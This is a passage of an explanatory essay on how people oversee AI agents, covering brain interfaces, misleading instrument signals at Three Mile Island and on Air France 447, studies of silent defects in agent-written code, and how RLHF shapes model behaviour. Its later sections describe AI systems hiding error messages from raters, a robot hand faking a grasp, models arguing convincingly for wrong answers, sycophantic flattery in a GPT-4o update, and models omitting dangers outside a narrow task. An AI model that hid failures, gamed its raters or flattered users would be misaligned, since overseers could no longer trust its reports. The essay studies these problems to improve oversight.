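Some people hope that brain implants will carry much more than this. Zheng and Meister quote Elon Musk, a co-founder of the implant company Neuralink, saying that people have a "bandwidth problem" because they communicate too slowly through their fingers. On this view, AI systems will exchange information so quickly that people will be left behind unless they connect their brains to computers more directly.

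Human output is slow, and a faster interface is valuable for people who cannot move or speak. *A High-Performance Speech Neuroprosthesis* (Willett et al., 2023) reports decoding attempted speech from electrodes in the brain of a woman with paralysis at 62 words a minute, with about a quarter of the words wrong when the vocabulary was large. At one bit per letter, this is roughly 5 bits per second before allowing for the mistakes. She gained a great deal, but her rate was no higher than an ordinary typist's.

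Zheng and Meister reply that thought, not transmission, limits the rate of communication, and suggest that Musk could use a telephone instead of an implant. They predict that an implant would not raise the rate, but they are extrapolating from people who use their senses and muscles, so they could be wrong. Still, the eyes already transmit far more than anyone can think about, so it is hard to see why another input would help.

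Oversight of a coding agent fits their reply well. If the developer needs 40 minutes to read a trace and 0.4 seconds to click "refuse", an interface that made the click instant would save less than 0.02% of her time. It could save more when she has to explain what is wrong, because typing a paragraph takes minutes, but speaking the explanation would save much of that time without surgery.

Faster transmission matters more when a person has already recognised a danger and is about to act. In *EEG Potentials Predict Upcoming Emergency Brakings during Simulated Driving* (2011), Haufe and colleagues detected drivers' intention to brake about 130 milliseconds before a system that relied on the pedal could. At 100 kilometres an hour, that would shorten the stopping distance by 3.7 metres. The system saves time because it doesn't have to wait for the driver to finish moving, but the driver still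 takes just as long to understand the road.

A more ambitious argument is that an implant could do some of the user's thinking. Musk has described adding a digital layer to the brain. Such a layer might read the agent's trace and alert the user to anything suspicious, but a program on her laptop could already do this. Moving the program into her head would not improve its detection rate, and she would still have to decide how far to trust it. She might also find its conclusions harder to doubt if they felt like her own thoughts.

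### Untested ground: language-model agents

The experiments described here involved skin lesions, robots and cars. None tested whether a person could catch a language-model agent's mistakes through sound, touch or brain responses, and there are reasons to doubt that the results would apply to that task.

An observer can usually recognize a collision or a wrong turn as an error when it happens, but an agent's mistake may become apparent only when the overseer compares two lines of a trace that she read ten minutes apart. It would then be unclear which two seconds of EEG a decoder should examine. Her brain would probably also respond to typos, awkward phrasing and surprising but correct results, which the decoder would have to distinguish from real faults.

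Sonification seems easier to apply, because a program can already assign a risk score to each of the agent's actions and could turn that score into a tone. The tone would be wrong whenever the score was, but a developer could hear it while looking at something else. It is unclear whether she would still pay attention to it after a month. Nurses responded more slowly as false alarms accumulated, and most of the robot operators did not want to hear their sounds all day.

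Researchers could test this by giving two groups of developers the same risk scores, one as text and the other as sound, while the developers do other work and the agent occasionally takes a planted harmful action. If the group with sound stopped more of these actions without refusing more harmless ones, sound would have improved oversight. If they only looked at the screen more often, sound would have drawn their attention without improving their understanding, as with the drivers who reached the wheel sooner but didn't change lanes any earlier.

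## When does a reassuring signal hide a fault?

An overseer can notice a signal at once, read it correctly and still draw the wrong conclusion. A fault is silent when every signal that reaches her looks normal, which can happen without anyone intending it. A signal may report something related to the fact that matters, for example that a command was sent rather than that it worked. It may come from the same source as the fault, so that one mistake produces both a wrong result and a reassuring account of it. Or it may stop in the conditions it is meant to detect, and its absence can then seem to show that nothing is wrong. Training can also reward a system for concealing faults, but the cases below can be explained without that.

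### The valve light at Three Mile Island

At 4 a.m. on 28 March 1979, the pumps feeding water to the steam generators stopped at the Three Mile Island 2 nuclear plant in Pennsylvania. *The Need for Change* (1979), the report of the President's Commission on the Accident at Three Mile Island, describes what happened next.

Without that water, the reactor's coolant heated up and its pressure rose. A relief valve opened as designed to let some of the coolant out, and eight seconds after the first pump stopped, the reactor shut itself down. The pressure then fell, and thirteen seconds into the accident the valve should have closed, but it stuck open. A light on the control panel showed that the electric power used to open the valve was off, and the operators took this to mean that the valve had shut.

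The light showed the command sent to the valve, not the valve's position. It gave the same reading whether the valve had closed or stuck open, so no one could have detected this fault from the light, however carefully they looked. The plant had installed the light because the valve had stuck open about a year before.

The valve stayed open for 2 hours and 22 minutes. Meanwhile, the operators misjudged how much coolant was left because they relied on a second instrument, which showed the water level in the pressurizer, a tank that connects to the reactor and controls its pressure. As water in the reactor turned to steam, the bubbles pushed the remaining water into this tank, so the level rose while the reactor was losing coolant.

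Emergency pumps had started automatically and were adding about 1,000 gallons a minute. The operators had been trained not to let the system fill completely, so they stopped one pump and cut the total flow to less than 100 gallons a minute. The Commission concluded that the core would have escaped damage if they had left the pumps alone, even with the valve stuck open.

Other signs pointed to the leak, but the operators had an explanation for most of them.

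| Sign of a leak | How the operators took it |
|---|---|
| The drain pipe below the valve reached 285°F, when a procedure gave 200°F as the sign of an open valve | Heat left over from the valve's brief opening, in a pipe that usually ran hot |
| An alarm at 4:11 for high water at the bottom of the reactor building | Water of unknown origin |
| A rising neutron count at 4:20, caused by steam in the core | Nobody recognised what it meant |
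| Violent shaking in the coolant pumps after 5:00, because they were pumping steam | A danger to the pumps, which the operators shut down |

More than 100 alarms had gone off within minutes, and one operator later told the Commission that he would have liked to throw away the alarm panel. The Commission also blamed poor training, confusing procedures and a control room whose designers had never tested it against a serious accident. The light was only one of several causes, but a crew that already believed the valve had closed had less reason to see a pattern in the other signs.

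At 6:22 someone closed a backup valve and stopped the leak. It is unclear whose idea this was. The reactor supplier's representative had asked on a conference call whether the valve was shut, and one operator credited a supervisor arriving for the next shift. Neither man had spent the previous two hours relying on the light. The operator also testified that the crew closed the valve because they could think of nothing else to try.

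By then, much of the fuel was overheating. The Commission expected no detectable increase in cancer from the radiation that escaped, but it estimated that the accident would cost at least a billion dollars.

A coding agent's messages often resemble the valve light. For example, "Refund submitted" may mean only that the program sent a request to the payment company, not that the customer has the money.

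### Code that passes its checks

Passing tests have a similar weakness. They show that a program handled the cases someone chose to test, but not whether it does everything the developer asked for. In *Looks Fine to Me*, Dissanayake, Weerasinghe and colleagues (2026) tested whether people notice the difference.

The 36 participants were 19 to 35 years old and knew at least basic Python. Each did six short tasks with a coding agent, in two rounds of three. In each round, the agent wrote correct code for one task. For another, it wrote faulty code that failed the automatic checks, and a comment explained the problem. For the remaining task, it wrote code with a silent defect, which was wrong but passed every check. Participants needed a passing result before they could submit their work, and the instructions warned them that the checks covered only basic functionality.

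In one task, the agent's code had to add up what each club member owed, but it ignored refunds instead of subtracting them. Rerunning the supplied example might not reveal this error. A participant could find it by entering a charge and an equal refund, which should total zero, or by reading the code closely.

In the first round, participants found and fixed 10 of the 36 silent defects (28%). They then saw how their solutions had actually performed, and in the second round they fixed 18 of 35 (51%). The rate varied by task, from 75% for the refunds to 8% for a timetable in which the code merged two classes if one began just as the other ended. The overall rate therefore depends heavily on which defects the researchers planted.

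Participants rated their confidence that each solution met all the requirements. When they missed a silent defect, they rated their confidence 4 or 5 out of 5 in 79% of cases (34 of 43). Average confidence was 4.3 for fixed defects and 4.1 for missed ones in the first round, and 4.2 and 3.9 in the second. An employer who used these ratings to choose which code to review again would have gained very little. Seeing their results after the first round did not make participants noticeably less confident in the second.

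Skill mattered more than confidence for fixing silent defects. Beginners fixed 17% of them, intermediate programmers 39% and advanced programmers 57%, but there were only six beginners and seven advanced programmers. People who often used AI agents did no better than people who rarely did.

Participants spent an average of 10.8 minutes on tasks where they fixed the silent defect and 5.8 minutes on tasks where they missed it. Participants who found the defect also had to repair it and test the repair, so the difference doesn't show that five more minutes would have helped those who missed it.

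A similar problem affects the ratings of thoroughness. Sixteen people fixed one silent defect and missed the other, and on average they rated their checking almost a point higher on the task where they succeeded. They may have checked more carefully, or finding a defect may have convinced them that they had. The ratings were also useful only for comparing the same person's checking across tasks, because participants who generally gave high ratings did not check more than those who gave low ones.

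### Where the checking broke down

Hardly anyone simply trusted the passing checks. Dissanayake and colleagues used recordings and logs to trace how far participants got in each of the 71 tasks with a silent defect.

| Step | Tasks that reached it |
|---|---|
| Did some checking beyond the required checks | 65 |
| Checked a risk specific to the task | 40 |
| Produced evidence that exposed the defect | 35 |
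| Recognised the defect | 30 |
| Fixed it | 26 |

Participants most often fell short by making only general checks. In 23 tasks, they did things like rerun the supplied example or ask the agent to check its work, but didn't check for a specific risk. When participants did check for a specific risk, they went on to fix the defect in 26 of 40 tasks (65%). In the other 31 tasks, they fixed only two defects.

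Evidence of a fault helps only people who know what the normal result would look like. In five tasks, the participant produced output that revealed the defect but failed to see what it meant. The Three Mile Island operators made the same kind of mistake with the hot drain pipe.

The second round shows that people can get better at choosing and reading checks. Participants did extra checking in just over nine out of ten tasks, about as often as in the first round, but the share who recognised the defect rose from 31% to 54%. This improvement might not last in ordinary work. One participant who learned that a solution had failed suspected a trap and checked more thoroughly from then on, but developers at work rarely get such prompt proof that they missed something.

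Real work differs from the experiment in other ways too. Two out of three tasks began with faulty code, but people miss more faults when faults are rare. On the other hand, one participant admitted to trying less hard because nothing was at stake. The tasks were also much smaller than a real project, so participants could have read all of the agent's code.

### After a visible failure

Before the experiment, the researchers interviewed 12 regular users of AI. One described accepting output without much thought until the AI cited an article that did not exist, which reminded them to start verifying again. The main study tested how long the effect of such a reminder lasts.

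Participants fixed 12 of 24 silent defects (50%) when the defective task came immediately after a visible failure, but 1 of 11 (9%) when a task with correct code came in between. This fits the idea that a visible failure makes people careful and a single success makes them relax again.

The evidence for this is weak because the 9% comes from only six people and 11 tasks, and one more fixed defect would have doubled it. The tasks also differed in difficulty and did not appear equally often in each position, though the gap remained after the researchers adjusted for this. Participants fixed about 40% of silent defects whether or not they had already encountered a visible failure. If the effect of that failure had merely worn off, the rate should have returned to about 40% rather than fallen to 9%. Perhaps a success after a failure reassures people more than a success with no earlier failure,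 but the low rate could easily be chance.

Seeing some faults does little to keep a developer alert to the ones she doesn't see. After a crash, she may read the next change closely, but she may go back to skimming after one clean result.

### Gaze, heart rate and pauses

A person's physical responses might show whether she is overseeing well, even if her confidence doesn't. Participants wore glasses that tracked their eyes and a watch that recorded their heart and breathing.

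People's eyes stopped on something about 147 times a minute in tasks where they fixed the silent defect and 167 times in tasks where they missed it. This difference probably came from comparing different people, because the 16 people who fixed one defect and missed another stopped slightly more often in the task where they succeeded. An employer who treated fewer stops as a sign of care would have rewarded people for how their eyes normally move.

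None of the heart or breathing measures reliably separated fixed defects from missed ones, or tasks with faulty code from tasks with correct code. They mostly showed people settling down as the session went on. Better equipment might still find a difference, because the researchers discarded the pulse readings from the glasses as too noisy, and an average over a whole task could hide a brief reaction.

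Pauses in typing were more informative. Participants spent 62% of the time not typing in tasks where they fixed the defect, compared with 43% in tasks where they missed it. They may have been reading or thinking. But a developer who has left her desk isn't typing either, so software that measured oversight by pauses would also need to detect what she was doing during them.

### When an agent reports on its own work

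Many participants asked the agent itself for reassurance. One asked it to write tests and then ran them. Another pasted in the instructions and told it to handle unusual cases. By contrast, one participant noticed that the supplied example never tested a rule about capital letters, tried that case, and saw the code fail.

An agent's tests can be useful, but the same agent writes both the tests and the code. Suppose it believes that a refund works like a cancelled charge and should not affect the total. It writes code that ignores refunds, then a test that expects the total to stay the same, and the test passes. In its summary, the agent honestly reports that the code handles refunds and that all the tests pass. The developer now has three reassuring signals, but they all come from the same misunderstanding, so together they provide little more evidence than one would.

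Reading the tests would expose the misunderstanding only if she noticed that the expected total was wrong. She might not notice, judging by the title of a paper that Dissanayake and colleagues cite, *Programmers Are Poor and Overconfident Judges of LLM-Generated Assertions* (2026). An assertion is the line of a test that states the expected result.

A self-report is more useful when an agent reports a problem than when it reports success. Suppose an agent misunderstands one job in ten. It reports success on 98% of the jobs it understands and 90% of those it misunderstands. A report of success then lowers the chance of a misunderstanding only from 10% to 9.3%, while a report of a problem raises it to 36%. These figures are invented, but the pattern holds whenever an agent usually fails to notice its own misunderstandings. An overseer should follow up every doubt the agent expresses and give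 its reassurances little weight.

An agent's written reasoning can reveal more than its summary because the agent writes it while working, so it may record where the agent guessed. In the aquarium example, the trace included the guessed price of a child's ticket, while the final answer showed no sign of a guess. But reasoning that starts from a misunderstanding can be sensible at every later step, and the written steps may not be the ones that determined the action. In September 2026 OpenAI reported reduced monitorability for GPT-6 Astra, so overseers may not be able to rely on written reasoning in future models.

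The developer can check for herself by making a small purchase, refunding it and looking at the balance. This takes a few minutes, and the result does not depend on what the agent thought a refund was.

### The stall warning of Air France 447

Separate instruments can share a source of error too. On 1 June 2009, an Air France Airbus flying from Rio de Janeiro to Paris crashed into the Atlantic, killing all 228 people aboard. It had three independent systems for measuring airspeed, each with its own probe. The flight control computers rejected any reading that differed too much from the other two. That protects against a fault in one probe, but not against ice crystals blocking several at once, which is probably what happened.

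According to the 2012 final report by the BEA, the French accident investigator, the speed on the left-hand display dropped from about 275 knots to 60, followed moments later by the speed on the standby instrument. The autopilot disconnected, and the flight controls switched to a mode without their usual protection against a stall. An aircraft stalls when its wings meet the air at too steep an angle to hold it up. The cockpit did not directly display this angle, which pilots call the angle of attack.

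The co-pilot at the controls raised the nose, and the aircraft climbed and lost speed. The stall warning was a voice repeating "stall" followed by a chirping sound. It came on briefly, then continuously for 54 seconds, but the co-pilot kept raising the nose.

The stall warning then stopped, soon after the captain returned to the cockpit from his rest. The aircraft was falling at about 10,000 feet a minute, and its angle of attack had passed 40 degrees, so the stall was far worse than when the warning began.

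The stall warning went silent because of a rule in the warning system. The sensors that measure the angle of attack need enough airflow to give a valid reading, so if all three measured airspeeds were below 60 knots, the system treated the angles as invalid and could not give a warning. The rule existed largely to prevent false alarms, but the angle of attack was now so extreme that the measured speeds fell below 60 knots while the aircraft was still stalling.

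About half a minute later, the co-pilot lowered the nose, which is how a pilot begins to recover from a stall. The angle of attack decreased, the speed readings became valid and the warning sounded again. The alarm was briefly silent while the situation was at its worst, and it returned when the pilot did something that could have improved it. A pilot who judged his actions by the alarm would have concluded that lowering the nose was a mistake.

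It is uncertain how much this contributed to the crash. The crew had already failed to act on 54 seconds of continuous warning. According to the Flight Safety Foundation, they either thought the warnings were false or mistook the aircraft's shaking for a sign of flying too fast. The BEA noted that airline pilots regard excessive speed as a serious danger, partly because of their training. Training and expectations seem to have mattered more than the gap in the warning, but the BEA also recommended reviewing how stall warnings work at very low speeds, according to the aviation magazine Flying.

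An alarm that is either on or off can show only two conditions, but there are three: the system has detected danger, it has detected none, or it cannot determine whether there is any. The designer has to decide whether the alarm sounds in the third case. Anthropic's quick filter for coding agents is instructed to block an action when in doubt, so uncertainty produces an alarm, usually a false one. The stall warning stayed silent when it had no measurement. That avoids false alarms, but the pilots could not tell whether the silence meant there was no stall.

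An agent's overseer faces the same ambiguity when her screen shows no alerts. The monitor may have checked everything and found nothing, or it may have crashed. At Three Mile Island, the printer that recorded alarms fell more than two hours behind and jammed, and several instruments ran off the end of their scales. Like the stall warning, the printer and instruments failed in conditions their designers had not planned for, when operators most needed information.

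### Hazards outside the assigned task

A report can also omit a danger because nobody asked about it. Shin (2026) wrote 64 short descriptions of chest scans for *The inattentional gap in task conditioned AI models*. Each mentioned a nodule (a small lump in the lung) and an unrelated finding that could kill the patient, such as trapped air compressing a lung. Four language models read them under different instructions.

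When Shin asked the models for all significant findings, they mentioned the dangerous one almost every time. When he asked for a detailed assessment of the nodule, GPT-4o mentioned the dangerous finding in 8% of cases, GPT-4o mini in 9%, Claude Sonnet 4.6 in 48% and Claude Haiku 4.5 in 53%. None of the models ever mentioned it when he told them to report only the nodule.

The models could therefore report the danger but left it out when their task was narrow. GPT-4o and GPT-4o mini completed the nodule assessment in about nine out of ten cases, and in roughly seven out of ten they did so without mentioning the other finding. A reviewer who checked only whether the model had completed the assessment would have approved those reports.

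Shin found something similar with images. He added a yellow star or a faint disc to chest images and asked models to count the ribs. GPT-4o never mentioned the star while counting, though it nearly always did when asked to describe everything it saw. The test resembles an experiment in which 83% of radiologists searching scans for nodules failed to report a picture of a gorilla in them. Shin doesn't claim that models and people overlook things for the same reason.

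A model told to report only the nodule can fairly be defended as obeying when it omits everything else. But a request for a detailed assessment of the nodule does not forbid mentioning other findings, and most doctors who asked for one would want to know about a collapsing lung. Shin replies that obedience is the problem, because the better a model follows a badly chosen task, the more it leaves out.

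More capable models did not always do better. On 24 of the descriptions, Gemini 2.5 Pro mentioned the danger in at most 9% of cases when given a narrow task. GPT-5 never mentioned it, but many of its responses were empty, which left only nine pairs for the comparison with a nodule assessment. Claude Opus 4.8 mentioned the danger in 83% to 96% of cases, and in 96% even when Shin explicitly prohibited mentioning it. A reader therefore needs to know which model wrote a clean report to judge whether the lack of a warning means there is no danger.

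The study has clear limits. Shin worked alone, generated the descriptions from templates and used two language models to judge the answers, with only spot checks by a person. Several of the models are old. Real scans and requests are less tidy than those in the study. A short trial with real X-rays produced similar omissions but no reliable figures.

Coding agents probably have the same weakness, though Shin did not test any. An agent repairing a checkout page might open a file that stores customers' passwords without encryption. If the developer asked only about the checkout page, its summary could answer her request accurately and completely without mentioning the passwords.

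Shin also gave a second model both the original description of the scan and the narrow report on the nodule, and asked it to look for any critical finding that the report had left out. The model was able to recover all 24 omissions because it saw the description as well as the report.

The second model also raised a false alert on 3 of 24 descriptions that contained no hidden danger. One alert was a disagreement with the recommended follow-up for the nodule, and the other two were about missing statements that something was normal or stable. None reported an emergency that didn't exist. But if one scan in 100 contained a danger the doctor hadn't asked about, only about one alert in 13 would be correct at that false-alarm rate, and a busy doctor might start ignoring the alerts.

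## What does a system learn when it is trained on quick human approval?

When a developer clicks "approve", she lets one action go ahead. If a company also uses her clicks to train the agent, her approvals make similar behaviour more likely in sessions she will never see. If she approves an action with a fault that her screen didn't show, training rewards the fault too and can make it more common.

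### From comparisons to a reward

The best-known way to train on such judgments is reinforcement learning from human feedback, or RLHF. It has three steps:

1. People compare two outputs, such as two answers to the same question, and choose the better one. These people are usually called raters.
2. A second neural network, the reward model, learns from their choices to give any output a score, called its reward.
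3. The system produces many new outputs, the reward model scores them, and training makes high-scoring outputs more likely.

The reward model has to turn choices into scores. Christiano, Leike and colleagues (2017), in *Deep Reinforcement Learning from Human Preferences*, used a formula that resembles the rating system for chess players:

probability that a rater prefers A to B = 1 / (1 + *e*<sup>−(*r*<sub>A</sub> − *r*<sub>B</sub>)</sup>)

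where *r*<sub>A</sub> and *r*<sub>B</sub> are the two rewards. Equal rewards predict an even split. A lead of one point predicts that raters will choose A 73% of the time, and a lead of two points predicts 88%. After each real choice, training adjusts the reward model to reduce −ln(*p*), where *p* is the probability it had given to that choice. This penalty is 0.13 if the model had given the choice 88% and 2.1 if it had given it 12%, so confident mistakes cause the largest corrections.

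In the third step, training a language model usually involves a compromise. Shapira, Benadè and Procaccia (2026), in *How RLHF Amplifies Sycophancy*, write the goal as making this quantity as large as possible:

average reward − (1/β) × divergence from the original model

The divergence measures how far output probabilities have moved from their starting values, and β sets how strongly training favours reward. In the ideal solution, each output's new probability is proportional to its original probability times *e*<sup>β × reward</sup>. Training therefore shifts probability towards outputs that the reward model scores highly, whether or not those scores are accurate.

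### How 900 answers taught a backflip

A choice between two outputs carries at most one bit, and usually less. Christiano and colleagues assumed that people answered at random 10% of the time, no matter how obvious the difference was. Half of those answers would be wrong, or one in 20 overall, so an answer would carry at most 0.71 bits. If raters pick the better output only 75% of the time, an answer carries 0.19 bits, the same as the brain-signal decoder with that accuracy.

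A predictable answer carries almost no information. The researchers therefore trained several reward models and mostly asked people about pairs on which the models disagreed. Disagreement was only a rough guide to which questions were worth asking, and on some tasks this method did worse than choosing pairs at random.

People taught a simulated one-legged robot to do backflips in less than an hour by making about 900 comparisons. For each comparison, they watched two video clips, each one to two seconds long, and chose the one that looked more like a backflip. Their choices provided about a quarter of a bit per second, far below the ten bits per second at which people can act deliberately.

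So few bits of feedback were enough because they only had to describe the goal. OpenAI's *Learning from human preferences* (2017) includes a six-line reward function for the backflip, which took the researchers two hours to write by hand and produced a less elegant backflip than the feedback did. The robot still had to learn how to move its joints, but it could do so by trial and error in about 70 hours of simulated practice. The reward model scored every attempt, so nobody had to watch most of them.

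In TAMER, which Knox and Stone presented in 2009, a person watched the system and pressed buttons to reward or punish what it did. TAMER learned to predict the trainer's judgments. A later method by Christiano and colleagues did this too, and trained systems to control simulated robots and play Atari games with human feedback on less than 1% of their interactions. Christiano and colleagues point out that TAMER dealt with much simpler tasks, which a system could learn fairly quickly.

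The reward model has to predict how people would judge the other 99%. In one test, the researchers collected all the comparisons at the beginning of training instead of throughout. On the video game Pong, the system sometimes learned to avoid losing points but not to score them, which led to extremely long rallies that repeated the same moves. The early comparisons had captured only part of the goal. Collecting new comparisons as behaviour changes can correct this mistake if the raters can see it.

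### The robot hand

In another OpenAI experiment, a robot hand was supposed to grasp an object, and raters judged it from video. The hand learned to place itself between the camera and the object so that it only appeared to grasp it.

The image on the raters' screen gave little sense of depth, so a hand in front of the object looked much like a hand around it. Hovering in front was also easier than reaching around it. The system could learn to do this without representing the camera or the raters, because the hand sometimes ended up in front of the object by chance and people approved. More comparisons of the same kind would have strengthened the mistake.

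OpenAI fixed the problem by adding thick white lines to the video to help the raters judge depth. Their feedback was as limited as before, but they could now see enough to choose correctly. In The Register's *OpenAI, DeepMind double team to make future AI machines safer* (2017), Dario Amodei, one of the researchers, suggested letting people give feedback in words or point to good behaviour on the screen, which would convey more in less time. That could speed up learning, but it would not have helped with the robot hand, because the raters would have pointed to the false grasp and praised it.

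### What a rater infers from a missing error message

An agent's work offers many more ways to look successful than a robot hand does, because the rater may see only a log or a summary. Lang, Foote and colleagues (2024), in *When Your AIs Deceive You*, worked out mathematically what RLHF does in this situation. In their model, a rater sees part of what happened, forms a belief about the rest and judges the work by its average value under that belief. They prove that, even with unlimited comparisons, RLHF favours the behaviour that looks best to the rater rather than the one that is best. (The proof assumes that the same events always produce the same log.)

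In one example, an agent has to install the drivers for a graphics chip and then CUDA, software that lets programs do calculations on the chip. The rater reads a log, but the agent can keep error messages out of it by sending them to `/dev/null`, which discards whatever it receives.

Suppose the rater gives 1 point for working drivers and 10 more for a successful CUDA installation. She subtracts 5 points for a failed installation and 1 more for hiding the failure. CUDA installs successfully half the time. If only the drivers appear in the log, she thinks it equally likely that the agent stopped after installing the drivers (1 point) or that it tried CUDA, failed and hid the error (−5 points). She therefore values such a log at the average, −2.

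| What the agent does | True average value | Average value to the rater |
|---|---|---|
| Installs the drivers and stops | 1 | −2 |
| Tries CUDA and logs any error | 3.5 | 3.5 |
| Tries CUDA and hides any error | 3 | 4.5 |

Suppose an agent that logs its errors gets 11 points half the time and −4 the other half, for an average of 3.5. An agent that hides its errors gets 11 or −5, for an average of 3, but the rater sees its failures as −2, so its average appears to be 4.5. RLHF therefore trains the agent to hide errors. Lang and colleagues call this deceptive inflation: the rater overestimates the agent's work more than she would if it behaved optimally, and the work looks better to her as a result. This definition does not require the agent to intend to deceive.

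The rater in the example is already quite suspicious, putting the chance that a missing message means a hidden failure at 50%. Her estimate would have to exceed 83% before honest logging looked better than hiding the failure.

But a very suspicious rater causes a different problem. Suppose CUDA installs only 10% of the time and the rater is 90% sure that a missing message means a hidden failure. Stopping after the drivers is the best choice because it is worth 1 point, while trying CUDA is worth −2.5 on average. But the rater values stopping at −4.4, so RLHF teaches the agent to try CUDA anyway to show that it isn't hiding a failure. This is overjustification, in which the agent sacrifices real value to avoid being underrated. Lang and colleagues prove that if the behaviour RLHF prefers differs from the best behaviour, it must involve deceptive inflation, overjustification or both.

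The theory leaves out some things that could protect a rater. It keeps her beliefs fixed during training, whereas a real person might discover a few hidden errors and become more suspicious. If she reasoned perfectly and knew exactly how the agent behaved, the apparent and true values would match. But the theory also assumes that she knows how much each outcome is worth and weighs the possibilities consistently, which overestimates most people who have only a few seconds to decide.

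### People who approved more and caught less

Lang and colleagues tested their examples with a simulated rater. In *Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF*, Wen, Zhong and colleagues (2024) measured how RLHF affects real people's judgments on two tasks. In one, a language model chose between two answers to a question about a long passage and argued for its choice. The 35 people who judged these answers could read the passage and had three minutes for each question. In the other, a model wrote a program to solve a problem. Ten students with Python experience had ten minutes to decide whether each program was correct and could run it on their own test cases. Participants earned more money for correct judgments.

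The researchers trained the question-answering model with RLHF in two ways, one using a reward model trained on people's judgments of similar arguments and the other using a reward model trained on the preferences of users of Chatbot Arena, a website where people compare chatbots. They had too few human judgments of programs to train a reward model, so they rewarded each program that passed the two simplest tests for its problem. This imitated the students, who typically wrote two or three simple tests per program. People then judged outputs from before and after training without knowing which were which.

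| | Questions, trained on judgments of arguments | Questions, trained on chatbot preferences | Programs |
|---|---|---|---|
| Change in approval rate | +6.0 points | +9.4 points | +14.3 points |
| Mistaken judgments | 42.9% → 58.5% | 40.8% → 48.2% | 31.3% → 45.7% |
| Wrong outputs accepted | 41.0% → 65.1% | 46.7% → 70.2% | 29.6% → 47.9% |

The models barely became more accurate, but people approved their output more often and caught fewer of their errors. The share of wrong programs that people caught fell from about 70% to 52%. Approval and mistaken judgments rose by almost the same amount, so nearly all of the new mistakes must have been wrong programs that people accepted. When a model trained on judgments of arguments answered questions, people misjudged its answers 58.5% of the time, more often than if they had guessed at random.

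The students spent slightly longer on programs from the model trained with RLHF than on the original model's (558 seconds compared with 540) and wrote slightly more tests for them. But the trained model's wrong programs often passed every test the students wrote, including tests not used in training. In one case, the trained model's program passed only 27% of the full set of tests, compared with 58% for the original model's program, but it was the only one of the two to pass the student's own tests. The trained model also wrote more tangled code with fewer separate functions, which made mistakes harder to find by reading. When answering questions, it gave more consistent arguments for wrong answers and invented more convincing evidence.

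A control experiment suggests that the weak reward caused the problem, rather than reinforcement learning in general. When the researchers rewarded true correctness instead, the models became more accurate and their wrong answers misled people far less often. For programs, this meant passing all the tests for a problem, 34 on average, rather than only two.

The study shows that training on an imperfect stand-in for human judgment can weaken human judgment too, but it does not show how much haste contributes. The people with time limits evaluated the models, but their answers were not used in training. People with no time limit made the judgments behind one of the question-answering rewards. The models were also small, with about 7 billion parameters (the numbers that training adjusts), and the most capable models are now much better at both tasks. A more capable model might make fewer mistakes,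 but those mistakes could be harder to spot.

### How a mild preference becomes a strong one

Raters can also steer a system wrong even when they have all the facts they need, because people like to hear that they are right. Sycophancy is a language model's tendency to agree with its user even when the user is mistaken. Shapira and colleagues analysed how RLHF can increase it.

Suppose a user states a false belief, and the original model agrees with it 30% of the time. Raters choose the agreeing answer over the correction 62% of the time, which corresponds to a reward half a point higher. If every agreeing answer has the same advantage, the odds of agreement in the ideal solution are *e*<sup>β/2</sup> times the original odds.

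| Strength of training (β) | Agreement with the false belief |
|---|---|
| 0 (original model) | 30% |
| 1 | 41% |
| 4 | 76% |
| 10 | 98% |

The raters only mildly prefer agreement and would still choose the correction 38% of the time. Strong training turns this mild preference into near-constant agreement because the system learns to give the answer with the highest score, rather than to imitate the raters.

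In the same analysis, training makes the model less sycophantic if raters prefer corrections. A model that rarely agrees with false beliefs before training also agrees with them less often afterwards. If it started at 1%, it would agree 7% of the time at β = 4, rather than 76%. But even if corrections score better on average, strong training can still favour agreement when a few agreeing answers score extremely well.

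In experiments, Shapira and colleagues found that reward models scored agreement above correction on many prompts, but not all, and that this gap shifted model behaviour in every configuration they considered. Optimisation amplified a preference for agreement that the reward model had already learned.

### The GPT-4o update

In April 2025, OpenAI released an update to GPT-4o, the model behind ChatGPT at the time, and withdrew it within days. According to OpenAI's account, *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025), the new version flattered users and also validated their doubts, fuelled their anger and encouraged them to act on impulse.

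OpenAI had combined several changes that each looked beneficial when tested separately. One was a new reward based on the thumbs-up and thumbs-down buttons that users can press after an answer. OpenAI found this signal useful because a thumbs-down usually means something is wrong. But it believes the changes together weakened its main reward signal, which had limited sycophancy. It also believes the users' ratings probably made the sycophancy worse, because they can favour agreeable answers. In its first statement, *Sycophancy in GPT-4o* (2025), the company also said it had focused too much on short-term feedback.

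The checks before release had much the same weakness as the training. OpenAI gave the update to a small group of users and looked at their thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings, their preferences between answers and how much they used it. The results were good, but if users reward flattery, a flattering model will score well both in training and in a test that relies on similar ratings. The good results therefore added little evidence that the model was sound.

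Some expert testers felt that the model's behaviour was slightly off, though none specifically reported sycophancy, and OpenAI had no test for it in its release process. OpenAI gave more weight to encouraging numbers from users than to the vague doubts of a few experts. It finished the release on Friday 25 April, saw by Sunday that the model was misbehaving and began to restore the earlier version on Monday.

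This is OpenAI's own early assessment, and OpenAI did not publish an experiment that separated the effect of the thumbs-up data from that of the other changes. Ryan Lowe, a former OpenAI researcher quoted in *GPT-4o sycophancy post mortem*, considers it risky to include thumbs-up data at all, because nobody understands all the ways it can go wrong. OpenAI has not taken that position, but it promised to test for sycophancy before releases and to let concerns about a model's behaviour block a release even when the user numbers look good.

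### Correcting the reward

One remedy is to correct the reward model instead of the ratings. Shapira and colleagues derive a penalty for agreement that is just large enough to keep RLHF from making a model more sycophantic, while changing its other behaviour as little as possible. The method requires a way to detect when an answer agrees with the user, and it does not reduce the sycophancy the model had before RLHF.

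Lang and colleagues tried to correct for what raters cannot see. They gave the learning program an exact description of the rater's beliefs so that it could work out what her choices implied about her real preferences. In four small test cases, ordinary RLHF never found the best behaviour, while the corrected version found it in three, though they attribute one of those to luck.

In the remaining case, the first CUDA example above, the agent kept hiding errors. When CUDA installs successfully, the log looks the same whether or not the agent was set to hide errors. The rater's choices therefore cannot show how she would value each kind of success separately, and the program can wrongly infer that she likes the kind with hidden errors. Nobody has such an exact description of a real rater's beliefs. However, Lang and colleagues show that small mistakes in the description do little harm when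 the choices contain enough information.

### Asking for the rating later

Raters could also wait to give feedback until they know the outcome. Someone who has just talked to a shopping assistant can only predict whether she will be happy with her purchase, and the assistant can influence that prediction. Liang, Hu and colleagues (2025), in *RLHS*, tested whether showing raters the outcome first helps.

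In their main experiment, a chatbot that knew the features of three products advised customers who did not know them. Each customer had to choose one product or none. The researchers scored each choice by how well it served the customer. Buying nothing scored 0, and buying a product that lacked a required feature scored −1. A suitable product scored up to 1, depending on how its price compared with that of the cheapest suitable product.

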